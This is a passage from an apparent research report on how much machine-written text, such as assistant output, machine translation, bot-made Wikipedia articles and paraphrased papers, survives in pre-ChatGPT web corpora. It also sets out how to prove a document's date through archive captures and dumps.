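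The first machine text is also hard to detect in surveys of whole snapshots, because old pages dilute the new ones. In July 2026, 10% of all pages in Pew's sample showed signs of AI writing, compared with 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues avoided most of this dilution in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) by looking at pages newly added to the Internet Archive. According to a summary by Visokay and colleagues, the study found that about 35% of new English-language pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The study did not correct for detector error, which matters little when the estimate is 35% but would matter a great deal if it were 1%. A survey of pages first archived in 2021 and 2022 that corrected for this error would be a better test for early assistant output than any survey of whole snapshots.

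### Old Wikipedia articles and UN press releases

Brooks and colleagues tested a single, better-controlled source, English Wikipedia. Of the 2,965 old articles in their baseline, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31. The researchers had adjusted both detectors to flag about 1% of these articles, so the totals are not evidence of how many were AI-written. They would have been much the same if GPT-3 had written 50 of the articles.

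The overlap between the articles flagged by the two detectors is informative because the researchers did not fix it in advance. The detectors flagged none of the same old articles. If they had been flagging at random, the expected overlap would be 39 × 31 / 2,965, or about 0.4 articles, so having none in common is consistent with unrelated errors. Of the 2,909 articles created in August 2024, the detectors flagged 156 and 96. They had 45 in common, compared with about five expected by chance, so they often found the same articles when there was AI text to find.

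None of the 2,965 articles was flagged by both detectors, but the sample is small, so the share that both would flag could still be as high as 0.12%. One or both detectors also miss many AI-written articles.

A detector can flag an old article for reasons unrelated to GPT-3. Binoculars tends to flag text that its own language models saw in training, because they predict it easily, and those models had trained on Wikipedia. Machine translation may be another reason. Among the 2024 articles, Binoculars flagged 57 Italian ones, all by a contributor who had translated them from French Wikipedia, and GPTZero flagged none of them. Flagging a machine-translated page from 2019 as chatbot text would be a mistake, but the page is not entirely human writing either.

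The researchers found the only hint of a rise before ChatGPT in a smaller test on 8,326 press releases from United Nations country teams. GPTZero gave a high AI score to less than 1% of the releases in every year up to 2021, 1.6% in 2022, 12.5% in 2023 and as many as 20% in 2024. If the releases were spread evenly over the twelve years, 1.6% would be about 11 documents. Some of these could date from December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers suspect that translation into English contributed to the overall rise. Eleven documents are too few to establish that UN staff were using GPT-3, but official writing from 2022 deserves a closer look.

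### How much machine text could be left

The Pangram 4 check makes it possible to calculate an upper limit for the years 2019 to 2021. Two flags in 20,100 pages is a rate of 0.01%, but with so few flags the true rate could be several times higher. The conventional 95% interval extends to the rate at which two or fewer flags would occur only 2.5% of the time. That happens when the expected number of flags is 7.22:

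7.22 / 20,100 ≈ 0.036%

This limit applies to pages that Pangram 4 would flag. Dividing it by the detector's sensitivity gives a limit on all machine-written pages. If Pangram 4 caught only a tenth of older models' text, that second limit would be 0.36%.

Pew's figures yield a limit on growth. The flag rate on .com sites was 1.09% of 29,366 pages in the first half of 2021 and 1.07% of 23,734 pages in the second half of 2022. The difference is −0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.09, so the upper end of its 95% interval is

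−0.02 + 1.96 × 0.09 ≈ 0.16 points.

If the detector's error rates did not change over those two years, the rise in prevalence was at most 0.16 points divided by (s − e). The table shows both limits for different sensitivities to older machine text.

| Older machine text that the detector catches | Highest share of pages, 2019 to 2021 (Pangram 4) | Largest rise on .com, early 2021 to late 2022 (Open Pangram) |
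|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.036% | 0.16 points |
| Half | 0.07% | 0.32 points |
| A tenth | 0.36% | 1.8 points |

These limits help answer the earlier question of how much GPT-3 output people published. If customers had published 1% of the words that OpenAI's models generated before ChatGPT, those pages would have made up around 3.5% of an average snapshot. At a sensitivity of 72%, the flag rate on .com sites would have risen by about 2.5 points, but it did not rise. Publishing 0.1% of the words would have raised it by about 0.25 points, which is also above the limit, though this amount would fit within the limit if Open Pangram detects less than about 46% of GPT-3 text. At 0.01%, the effect would have been far too small to show up in Pew's survey.

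The limit calculated from the Pangram 4 check is less firm than it appears. The check pools pages from three years, but assistant output could only have reached the web from January 2021. Nine of the 30 snapshots date from 2021, which leaves 6,030 pages, and if both flagged pages came from that year, the limit for 2021 alone is 0.12%. Visokay and colleagues also sampled well-linked sites heavily. The two least-linked groups of sites hold about two-thirds of the web's usable pages but supplied less than a fifth of the old English-only pages in the sample. If they drew the 20,100 pages from that sample without adjusting for this, only about 3,800 came from the small-business and personal sites where generated marketing copy was most likely to appear, and the limit for those sites would be around 0.19%.

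None of the figures covers very short texts either. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and scored each remaining page as a whole. A generated two-sentence product description, or one GPT-3 comment in a long discussion, would rarely have gotten a page flagged.

A remainder this small is harmless for a survey of the web, but 0.036% of an average snapshot is about 570,000 pages. That rate is more than three times the one page in ten thousand used earlier as the example for post-training studies. To bring the limit down to one in ten thousand, a researcher would need to run a perfectly sensitive detector on about 36,900 pages and get no flags. With a detector that caught a tenth of the older text, it would take 369,000 pages. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives the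 standard price of Pangram 4.1 for documents of about 750 words. Either test is feasible, but at that price the smaller one would cost about $14,000 and the larger one about $140,000.

### Whether the argument is circular

A low flag rate on old pages can't show that people wrote them if researchers used the same pages to decide what counts as a false alarm. Brooks and colleagues calibrated on old pages, as did Visokay and colleagues, and Li and colleagues trained their detector on them. Any GPT-3 text in those pages would have been counted as human, so the low flag rates could partly result from assuming that people wrote the pages.

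This objection does not apply to some of the evidence. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4's own verdicts without adjusting its threshold to the old pages, so nothing prevented it from flagging hundreds of them. Pew's comparison over time does not assume that humans wrote the old pages. If GPT-3 text had been common enough to matter, it should have increased between early 2021 and late 2022, as OpenAI opened its API to more developers, and the flag rate should have risen too. Wrongly treating the 2021 pages as clean would not have hidden that rise. The overlap between detectors in the Wikipedia study also does not depend on labeling old pages as human, although the sample was small.

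The objection still applies to how companies train their detectors. Pangram Labs may have used old web pages as examples of human writing, and any machine text among them would have trained Pangram 4 to classify similar text as human. This seems unlikely to have had much effect for InstructGPT text, because it resembles ChatGPT's output. A commercial detector's training data surely contains many correctly labelled examples of ChatGPT's output, and a few mislabelled examples would not outweigh them.

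For text from base GPT-3 and GPT-2, the larger risk is that the detector was trained on too few examples, whether labeled human or AI. The AI-written examples used to train Open Pangram came from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all assistants released long after ChatGPT. A detector that has learned the style of recent assistants may fail to flag a GPT-3 blog post that reads like other blog posts. The limits in the table are therefore probably more reliable for assistant output than for language-model text in general, which suits a researcher who only needs an assistant-free corpus.

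Cleaning the test data can reintroduce the circularity. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents written by people. They had started with 11,689 documents labelled human and removed 2,002 that were not in English or looked suspect, including machine-translated web spam and pre-2022 web snippets with AI-written summaries attached. Pangram 4.1 had labelled 99.9% of the full set correctly, so it had flagged roughly a dozen documents, all of them among those removed. The removals were reasonable, and Desai and colleagues do not say that they made them because of the flags. But a flag on a supposedly human document can mean either that the detector is wrong or that the document does not belong in the test set, and the error rate of zero depends partly on having excluded the flagged documents.

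General-purpose language models, which now match specialised detectors in that study, can apply the cutoff rule unprompted. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge texts and explain its verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for entirely human texts, it cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. When it used the same argument about texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The date usually made little difference to the verdict. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on the prose changed. Still, anyone who uses such a model to check whether people wrote old pages should remove the dates first.

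Measuring how well detectors catch text known to come from the older models would be the most direct way to settle the question. Visokay and colleagues give one sensitivity figure for all the RAID texts together, which is little guide to how well detectors catch GPT-2 or GPT-3 text. A researcher could break the result down by model, test detection on OpenAI's public dataset of GPT-2 samples, and insert known GPT-3 and InstructGPT text into old web pages to see how many of the pages Pangram 4 flags. These measurements would replace the assumed sensitivities in the table. If sensitivity were near 87%, the limit for 2019 to 2021 would be about 0.04%. If it were near 10%, the old web could contain nearly ten times as much machine text without it showing up in the surveys.

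## Machine-written text found by searching and tracing corpora

Researchers can also find machine-written text without a detector. Some trace documents to a source known to produce text with software, such as a site that publishes automatic translations, and others search for phrases that people rarely write. Most of the machine-written text they have found from before ChatGPT came from translation software, article-writing bots and paraphrasing tools.

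### Translated patents in C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains 365 million English documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its makers wanted natural English, so they dropped lines without final punctuation, documents of fewer than five sentences, and any document that a language-identification program rated less than 99% likely to be English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted how much of the remaining text came from each website. The largest source was patents.google.com, where Google publishes patents from around the world and machine-translates the foreign ones into English.

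Dodge and colleagues sorted the site's roughly 90,700 patents in C4 by patent office. The United States had issued 70,489 of them. Offices that require a single language other than English, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea, supplied 9,588, or 10.6%. The researchers treat their figure of "more than ten percent" as an upper limit on translated patents, because some of these offices also accept a translation from the applicant. But the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization accept several languages, so some of their 6,737 patents could also be machine translations.

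The 9,588 patents are about one in 38,000 C4 documents, but they make up a larger share of the words because patents are long. C4 surely contains other machine text, but the researchers searched only this one site and did not estimate a total.

Many of the older patents were paper documents, scanned and converted to text with optical character recognition, which misspells some words and skips others. Some foreign patents were then machine-translated as well. A person wrote each original, so whether the result counts as machine-written is a matter of degree. C4's filters were unlikely to catch the translated patents, which consist mostly of complete English sentences.

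### Sentences in many languages

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation without knowing which sites used it. They started from pairs of matching sentences in different languages that other researchers had found in 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They then merged pairs that shared a sentence, so an English sentence with a Spanish and a Portuguese match became a group of three. The merged data contained 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages.

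Human translation is expensive, so a sentence that exists in eight or more languages is more likely to have been translated by machine. To test this, the researchers used a program to rate translation quality in samples of a million sentence pairs, across eight language pairs. They also measured the length of the English sentences and had linguists sort 10,000 of them by topic.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average quality score | Average English length (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation and opinion |
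|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5 to 7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

In every combination tested, quality fell as the number of languages rose. This is good evidence that software translated most of the largest groups, but it does not show how many sentences in the smaller groups were machine-translated.

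Of the sentences that had a translation at all, 57.1% were in groups of three or more languages. This is not the machine-translated share of the web. Only 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the snapshots had a translation, and many of those were originals. The researchers searched for 100 of the widely translated English opinion sentences and found that most came from low-quality articles on topics like "six tips for new boat owners". They found no sign that anyone had translated these articles into English, and suspect that publishers wrote them in English and had them machine-translated to earn advertising money.

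The problem is much worse in languages with little text online. For the ten languages with the least data, a sentence's group spanned 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of all web text in such languages is machine-translated. A date cutoff can't remove this text, because free translation software has been online since late 1997, about ten years before Common Crawl began.

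The collection may contain too much translated text, because the program that matched the sentences is more likely to match machine translations than human ones, and because Common Crawl often follows links from a page to its translations. But the method also misses any machine-translated page whose original the crawl did not collect.

### Wikipedia's article-writing bots

Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, and the articles they create are easy to trace because each article's history records which account created it. Lsjbot, written by Sverker Johansson, puts facts about species, rivers and mountains into standard sentences. It had created 2.7 million articles by 2014.

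Bots created nearly all of the roughly 6.1 million articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia, the second-largest edition, which has only about 245 active users. The Waray edition has about 80 active users and about 1.27 million articles, most of them created by the bot Lsjbot. Lsjbot was doing only maintenance by 2020, so a cutoff at ChatGPT's release would leave almost all of this text in a corpus. A researcher who wants to know how people write Cebuano would need to check who created each article and exclude those created by bots.

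### Tortured phrases in scientific papers

Paraphrasing software leaves clues when it replaces established technical terms with odd phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "irregular timberland" for random forest. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these substitutes in *Tortured phrases*. On 25 May 2021 they searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, an academic search engine, for 30 such phrases. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a journal from the large publisher Elsevier, had the most matches.

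The researchers estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles. They based this mainly on acceptance speed, since they had not checked every article for tortured phrases. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, and 389 of the suspect articles had taken less than 30 days.

Cabanac and colleagues at first suspected advanced language models. They ran a GPT-2 detector on the abstracts of those 389 articles, and 81% scored 0.9 or higher out of 1. But so did 36% of a set of Chinese abstracts they had put through Google Translate, so a high score could not show that a language model had written the text. When they gave the correct technical terms to Spinbot, a free website that replaces words with synonyms, it returned the tortured phrases. The Internet Archive has copies of the site from January 2011,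 eight years before GPT-2, so authors could have produced such phrases long before language models wrote fluent prose.

The researchers also cite an estimate that 4.29 papers per million come from programs such as SCIgen, which generate nonsense papers from scratch. Paraphrased papers are probably far more common. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that a program that screens for tortured phrases had flagged more than 18,000 articles, each containing at least five different ones, and that publishers had retracted only 2,900. These totals are not limited to papers from before ChatGPT.

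A fixed list finds only the phrases on it, and experts have to read papers to add more. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) tests ways to find new ones automatically. The best method caught 87% of the tortured phrases in the test data, but 39% of what it flagged was not tortured. The screening program can also flag honest papers that quote the phrases, so a person has to check each match. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicts that it will be flagged for this reason.

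Only clumsy software leaves tortured phrases, which is the larger gap in searching for them if a researcher needs assistant-free text. InstructGPT would be unlikely to turn "random forest" into "irregular timberland", so the search would miss nearly all papers paraphrased with it.

### ChatGPT's phrases in Common Crawl

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *FineWeb*, the company's web report on the project, describes measuring how often seven expressions occurred in each snapshot: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into".

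The frequency stayed about the same until snapshot 2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply. A delay of a few months after ChatGPT's release is unsurprising, because each snapshot recollects many old pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, much of it because later snapshots also contained it.

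The flat part of the curve is weak evidence that there was no assistant output before ChatGPT. People also write "delve" and "intertwined", and Hugging Face cautions that many ChatGPT texts contain none of the seven expressions. Suppose that 1% of human pages and 20% of assistant-written pages contain at least one of them. If assistants had written 0.1% of a snapshot, the share of pages with a match would be

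0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% = 1.019%.

An increase from 1% to 1.019% would be too small to see on a graph that rises steeply a few years later, although 0.1% of an average snapshot is 1.59 million pages.

The phrase "as a large language model" is more specific, and a page that contains it by accident was probably copied from a chatbot. But a human could have written "as a large language model, GPT-3 can…" in 2021. Searching C4 and the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, would show how often people wrote the phrase before assistants existed, since both predate InstructGPT. Dolma, a larger open corpus from 2024, could serve as the same kind of control only if the researcher first separated out its older pages.

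Unlike a commercial detector, a phrase search is cheap enough to run on every page. Suppose only one InstructGPT page in 10,000 contained a given phrase, and a search of all 1.59 billion pages in an average snapshot didn't find it. By the same 95% calculation used for the detectors, the snapshot could hold at most about 36,900 InstructGPT pages, or 0.002%, a much lower limit than the surveys gave. But nobody can use this limit without knowing how often InstructGPT wrote the phrase. Chatbots mostly use "as a large language model" in refusals and disclaimers, which may have been rare in InstructGPT's answers, and anyone could delete the phrase before publishing.

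### Models trained on single snapshots

Hugging Face had become interested in these phrases because some snapshots produced better models than others. For each of the 96 snapshots, its researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens. They calculated each snapshot's result by averaging six benchmark scores, one for each of the last three saved versions of both models. The 192 models took more than 60,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

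Models trained on some snapshots performed far worse than models trained on others, while those trained on the last few did well. The researchers checked whether the most common websites had changed or whether benchmark questions had got into the training text, but found no conclusive explanation. They then considered whether ChatGPT text had improved the recent snapshots. The phrase counts rose in the same period, but this does not show that ChatGPT text caused the improvement. Hugging Face concluded only that the newer text did not seem to do drastic harm.

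This comparison is not evidence about assistant-like behaviour either. Penedo and colleagues evaluated their models on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and they acknowledge that they gave the models no instruction training. A base model could score the same on these tests whether or not it had learned from its corpus to refuse requests politely. The 192 models differ mainly in the snapshot they were trained on, so a researcher could still use them to test for this by giving models from 2021 and 2024 snapshots the same post-training and comparing their refusals, although the newer snapshots also contain more human writing about ChatGPT.

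### Human-written and assistant-free

A corpus may be free of assistant text even if it contains machine-translated patents, Lsjbot articles and Spinbot paraphrases. Translated and paraphrased text mostly keeps the form of the original, so a base model trained on a machine-translated patent may learn some unnatural English, but not assistant behavior such as declining a request.

Researchers studying post-training can therefore keep this text in the corpus, and removing it would change the training data for no benefit. The numbered tips in the advice articles that Thompson and colleagues found may resemble a chatbot's answers, but the articles date from 2020 or earlier, before any assistant could have written them. If a base model trained on old text gives advice in lists, it could have learned to do so from such articles.

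Assistant output can remain in a corpus in translated form. If Google Translate puts a ChatGPT refusal into Cebuano, the text is still a refusal, but a search for English phrases won't find it. OpenAI's customers could also have used InstructGPT to translate or paraphrase text. The result would be assistant output by definition, though a faithful translation of a human's article would probably teach a model little about behaving like an assistant.

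## What a document's date proves

A cutoff is only as reliable as the documents' dates. Pew Research Center could trust the dates in its survey because Common Crawl recorded when it copied each page. People who collect text from live websites or download someone else's dataset often have only the date printed on the page, which the publisher can change at any time.

### The dates a text can carry

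A single text can have five dates, sometimes years apart. One is the date of a database dump, a file into which an organisation exports its whole site.

| Date | Who records it | What follows if it is before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The author, if anyone | The text is old, but outsiders can rarely check |
| First publication | The publisher | Some version of the text is old, if the publisher is right |
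| Last edit | The publisher or the hosting platform | The present text is old, if the record covers every change |
| Database dump | The organisation that exports the site | Everything in the file is old, if the export also finished before the cutoff |
| Capture | An independent archive or crawler | The stored text is old |

Only the capture date is proof by itself. Nobody can copy a text before someone has written it. If w is the day on which a text took its present form, and c is a day on which an independent archive stored it, then

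w ≤ c.

If an archive stored a text before 30 November 2022, the text must have been written before then. When archives have stored the same text several times, the earliest storage date is the latest date the text could have been written.

The date on a page doesn't prove that its text was written by then. Suppose a page is dated 2015 and a crawler captured it in 2024. The publisher may have posted something at that address in 2015 and rewritten it shortly before the capture, or may have put "2015" on a new article. The capture proves only that the text existed in 2024, so it could have been written as late as that year, although the whole page may be from 2015.

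Publishers add new text to old pages for honest reasons. *September/October 2022 crawl archive now available* (Nagel, 2022) announced a Common Crawl snapshot on 11 October 2022, and the post still has that date. It now includes a correction about a mistake that Common Crawl fixed on 27 October 2023, so part of the page is at least a year newer than its date.

Web servers can also report when a page last changed. In December 2022, Archives Unleashed (2022), a project that makes tools for studying web archives, announced a feature for analysing this last-modified date instead of the crawl date. The last-modified date is useful for studying how often sites change, but the publisher's server supplies it, so it is still a claimed date.

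Relying on web captures excludes some old text. If a family first put a diary from 1890 online in 2023, it would have no capture from before the cutoff, and a researcher would have to reject it unless there was other proof of its age, such as a printed edition. Accepting a page on its claimed date can admit text written after the cutoff, which is a worse mistake for an assistant-free corpus.

### The Unofficial Apple Weblog

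In 2024 a new owner refilled The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW), a technology blog started in 2004, with rewritten posts that looked ten or twenty years old. AOL had closed the blog in 2015, and Yahoo later sold the domain name, without the old posts, to a company called Web Orange Limited. According to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024), the new owner stated on the site that its team "meticulously rewrote the content from archived versions available on archive.org", the Internet Archive's website.

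The owner did not say whether it had used AI, but reporters who compared the posts with the originals had little doubt that it had. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reported that the company had run the old articles through a summarisation tool. MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) reported thousands of rewritten articles, as well as newly generated ones.

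Most of the clues people use to judge a page's age would have failed on these posts. Christina Warren, who wrote for TUAW from 2007 to 2009, found her name on posts going back to 2004. *The Unofficial Apple AI Weblog* (2024) quotes Adam Engst of the newsletter TidBITS, who noticed that the site's old web addresses worked again after being dead for years. The wording didn't help either. The Verge's *Early Apple tech bloggers are shocked* compared a post about the iPhone software iOS 7.1, which Apple released in 2014, with its rewrite. The original began "Today, as 7.1 rolled in", and the rewrite began "As version 7.1 was unveiled today". A program that estimates a text's age from the events it mentions would have dated the rewrite to 2014.

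Not every post had an old date. In *TUAW returns as a gross, zombie AI-generated garbage site*, Snell describes finding a piece about Mac software from the early 2000s under a former writer's name, dated 1 July 2024. A filter on the printed date would have removed it.

The old addresses could mislead even a researcher who checks web archives. The Internet Archive captured many TUAW pages before 2015, while their addresses still led to the original posts. A program that looks up only the first capture of each address will date the 2024 rewrite to 2014 or earlier. The program also has to compare the captured text with the text in the corpus. In this case they differ, and the researcher can use the archived original instead.

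MacRumors reports that TUAW's buyer had earlier revived iLounge, another site about Apple, with low-quality articles. Other people buy old websites for the same purpose. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Nebojša Vujinović explains that he began buying established websites, such as those of closed restaurants, because building up a new site takes a lot of work.

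### How many pages have a date

Most web pages don't have a publication date that a program can easily read. Pew's researchers looked for one in the HTML of the English-language pages they sampled from Common Crawl, and found it in about 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot. Some of the other pages probably show a date in their visible text or URL, so the share with no claimed date at all is probably lower than 85% to 90%.

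A researcher who kept only pages with an old date in their code would therefore discard at least 85% of a snapshot. Pew's researchers warn that their dated pages are not a random subset of the web. Blogging and news software tends to add a date automatically, while a plumber's home page or a list of products seldom has one, so a corpus of dated pages probably contains too much journalism. Capture dates avoid this problem because every page in a snapshot has one.

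Claimed dates are more useful for checking a collection that is already nearly old enough. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares human writing with text from base models and assistants. For one of its five kinds of writing, it uses 100 student essays from a dataset of essays from the website IvyPanda. The dataset was uploaded on 3 February 2023, 65 days after ChatGPT's release, so the upload date alone could not show that the essays were written before the release.

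The researchers looked up the publication date in the code of each essay's web page. They found dates for 95 essays. These ranged from May 2018 to November 2022, and 92 were before ChatGPT's launch. If the range is exact, the other three must be dated 30 November 2022, the day of the launch. The web pages of the remaining five essays no longer existed.

This is good evidence that most of the essays were old, but not proof. The dates are IvyPanda's own, and IvyPanda could have revised an essay in the 65 days before the upload without changing its date. The dataset can't include later revisions because it was uploaded in February 2023. The sample is also small. With three misses in 95, the usual 95% confidence interval allows for up to about 9% of the dataset's essays being dated on or after the launch. The Internet Archive might have copies of the five missing pages that would settle those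 cases.

Anand and colleagues could date their scientific abstracts more easily. The dataset gave no year for individual papers, but it came from a collection released in July 2020, so every abstract was written in or before 2020. Like a capture date, a collection's release date sets the latest possible date for everything in it, provided that nobody has changed the files since.

### Which Common Crawl snapshot to use

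The last Common Crawl snapshot completed before ChatGPT's release is CC-MAIN-2022-40. Common Crawl collected the snapshot's 3.15 billion pages between 24 September and 8 October 2022, according to Nagel's announcement. The crawl ended 53 days before ChatGPT came out and before OpenAI released text-davinci-003, so neither model can have generated any of its text unless someone had early access.

The next snapshot, CC-MAIN-2022-49, straddles the cutoff. Common Crawl's *November/December 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022) gives its dates as 26 November to 10 December. Anyone who selects snapshots by year, or by the "November" in the title, will include pages captured up to ten days after the release. The stored record of each page includes the exact time of capture, so a researcher can keep the early part. Four of the fifteen days came before 30 November. If the crawler worked at a steady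 pace, they account for about

4/15 × 3.35 billion ≈ 0.89 billion pages.

An earlier snapshot will have the same text for some of the later pages. But more than a third of the addresses in the crawl, 1.2 billion, were ones Common Crawl had never visited. If the crawl captured one of these on 3 December, Common Crawl has no older copy, and the researcher would need to find one in another archive.

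Both snapshots also have a large gap. On 22 September 2022, two days before the first snapshot began, Common Crawl introduced a faulty setting that blocked 23 groups of web addresses, including those ending in co.uk, com.au, com.br and co.jp, and did not correct it until October 2023. A corpus built only from CC-MAIN-2022-40 would lack most British, Australian, Brazilian and Japanese company websites. A researcher can fill the gap for these addresses with Common Crawl's August 2022 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2022-33, which predates the error.

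A researcher who wants to rule out InstructGPT as well needs a snapshot completed before January 2021, such as the one behind C4.

### Rules for the main sources

A Wikipedia article created in 2005 may contain chatbot text, because anyone can add to it later. Researchers therefore need a version saved before ChatGPT's release.

It is simpler to use a Wikipedia dump made before the cutoff. Dumps start on the 1st and 20th of each month, according to corpus-wrangler's notes *Downloading Wikipedia*, so the last one to start before ChatGPT's release would have been that of 20 November 2022. It may take some searching to find, because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, deletes its dumps after about six months. For this reason, researchers have deposited copies of some dumps, such as the Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April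 2017*, in a public data archive.

The other way is to take a recent dump that contains every version of every article and select the last version saved before the cutoff. Wikipedia's servers set the time on each version, so editors can't backdate their changes. Wikipedia's *Database download* warns that these files expand to several terabytes, while the current articles alone take up about 86 gigabytes. It recommends the smaller file to most users, but that file has only the current text of each article, even if the article was first written before the cutoff.

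The date in a dump's name is the day the export began. Wikimedia finished the article file of one dump named for 1 May 2024 on 2 May and the full edit history on 3 May, according to its *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024). That dump was for a small test site, and the English Wikipedia takes longer. A researcher using a dump dated just before the cutoff should check when each version was saved. Year labels are even riskier. The dataset *wikipedia 2022* includes an article version saved on 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

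Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, lets users edit old posts. Its public dumps give each post a creation date, a last-edit date and a last-activity date. The date to use is the last-edit date, or the creation date if nobody has edited the post. The last-activity date can be too late, because it changes when someone adds an answer. If a post was edited after the cutoff, researchers can recover the earlier wording from the dump's post-history file.

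**arXiv.** Scientists post papers to arXiv and can replace them at any time. A paper's arXiv number contains the month of its first submission, but the ordinary link leads to the newest version. A paper first submitted in 2021 may have an introduction that its authors rewrote with ChatGPT in 2024. arXiv keeps the old versions and records when it received each one, so the researcher should download the last version from before the cutoff. The date printed on the first page is less reliable because some authors use a command that inserts the current date whenever software rebuilds the document.

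**Code repositories.** Programmers usually keep code in Git, a system that stores each set of changes as a "commit" with two dates, one for when someone wrote the change and one for when someone added it to the project. Both dates come from the programmer's own computer, and they can be set to any day. Records kept outside the project are better evidence. GH Archive has recorded public activity on GitHub since 2011, and Software Heritage, an archive of source code, records when it visited each project.

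Each of these outside records dates a commit and all the commits leading up to it. Git calculates each commit's identifying code from the files, the dates and the code of the commit before it, so changing any earlier file would change every later code. If an archive recorded a commit's code in May 2021, the whole history leading up to that commit existed by then.

**News sites.** News pages often have a publication date and a modification date in their code, and the publisher controls both. Careful publishers mark their changes, as Engadget and The Verge did with dated updates to their TUAW articles, but others alter articles without a note. A capture from before the cutoff is the safest version to use. The article also has to be separated from the rest of the page, which may be newer. MacRumors published its TUAW story in July 2024, but the page's list of popular articles later showed summaries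 of stories from 30 and 31 August 2026.

The year on a scanned book's title page dates the printed words, but a corpus contains the text that software read from the scan. Someone may have reprocessed the scan in 2024 with a language model, which can replace smudged words with plausible ones or modernise the spelling without marking the change. A researcher can avoid this by finding a text file from before the cutoff or repeating the conversion with older software. Catalogue dates also need checking, because a library may list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, and a new edition of an 1890 novel may have an introduction from 2023.

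### A procedure for dating a document

The following steps give each document a latest possible date or reject it.

1. Save the exact text, along with its web address, version number or file name. Every later step is about this text, whatever else has appeared at the same address.
2. Collect the independent records of it. These include captures by Common Crawl or the Internet Archive, and dumps or datasets with a known release date. Times that a platform sets itself, as Wikipedia and arXiv do, are also acceptable if contributors can't change them.
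3. Compare the text in each record with the saved text, ignoring menus and advertisements. Set aside any record in which the text differs.
4. Take the earliest date among the matching records as the latest possible date. If there are no matching records, there is no such date, even if the page has a year printed on it.
5. Keep the document if the latest possible date is before 30 November 2022. Otherwise, look among the records set aside in step 3 for a version from before the cutoff. If there is one, replace the saved text with it and use that record's date. If there is none, reject the document.

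Archives usually record time in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in winter. A cutoff of 00:00 UTC on 30 November therefore falls at 4 p.m. on 29 November at OpenAI's offices, eight hours before the release date began there.

The article in *wikipedia 2022* from 30 December is about Elizabeth Marianne Blackwell, a British botanist who died in 1973. Nothing in the text shows when it was written, so its latest possible date is when Wikipedia saved this version, a month after the cutoff. The researcher instead uses the last version in the article's history saved before 30 November, and takes that version's save time as its latest possible date. The December edit may have changed only a comma, but using the older version makes it unnecessary to check. If the article did not exist before the cutoff, the researcher rejects it.

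A researcher might find an undated blog post about repotting orchids in a snapshot from 2024. Orchids need much the same care every year, so the advice doesn't help date the post. The index of Common Crawl shows that the crawler also visited the address on 1 October 2022. The first six paragraphs are the same in both copies, but only the 2024 copy ends with a list of frequently asked questions, so the older capture can't date the whole 2024 page. The researcher keeps the six paragraphs from the older copy, with 1 October 2022 as their latest possible date, and leaves out the questions. If the crawler had first visited the address in 2024 and no other archive had an earlier copy, the researcher would have to reject the whole post, even if the blogger had written it in 2012.

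## Tests of how often date limits fail

Checking every document against independent archives is slow, so many projects apply a date limit and assume it worked. Researchers have tested this assumption by setting a limit and then looking for later text. Most study forecasting, finance or history, and look for signs of later events rather than chatbot prose. Their limits range from 1840 to 2025, but the date errors they found could also let assistant output into a corpus that is supposed to end on 30 November 2022.

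### Old Wikipedia versions in new corpora

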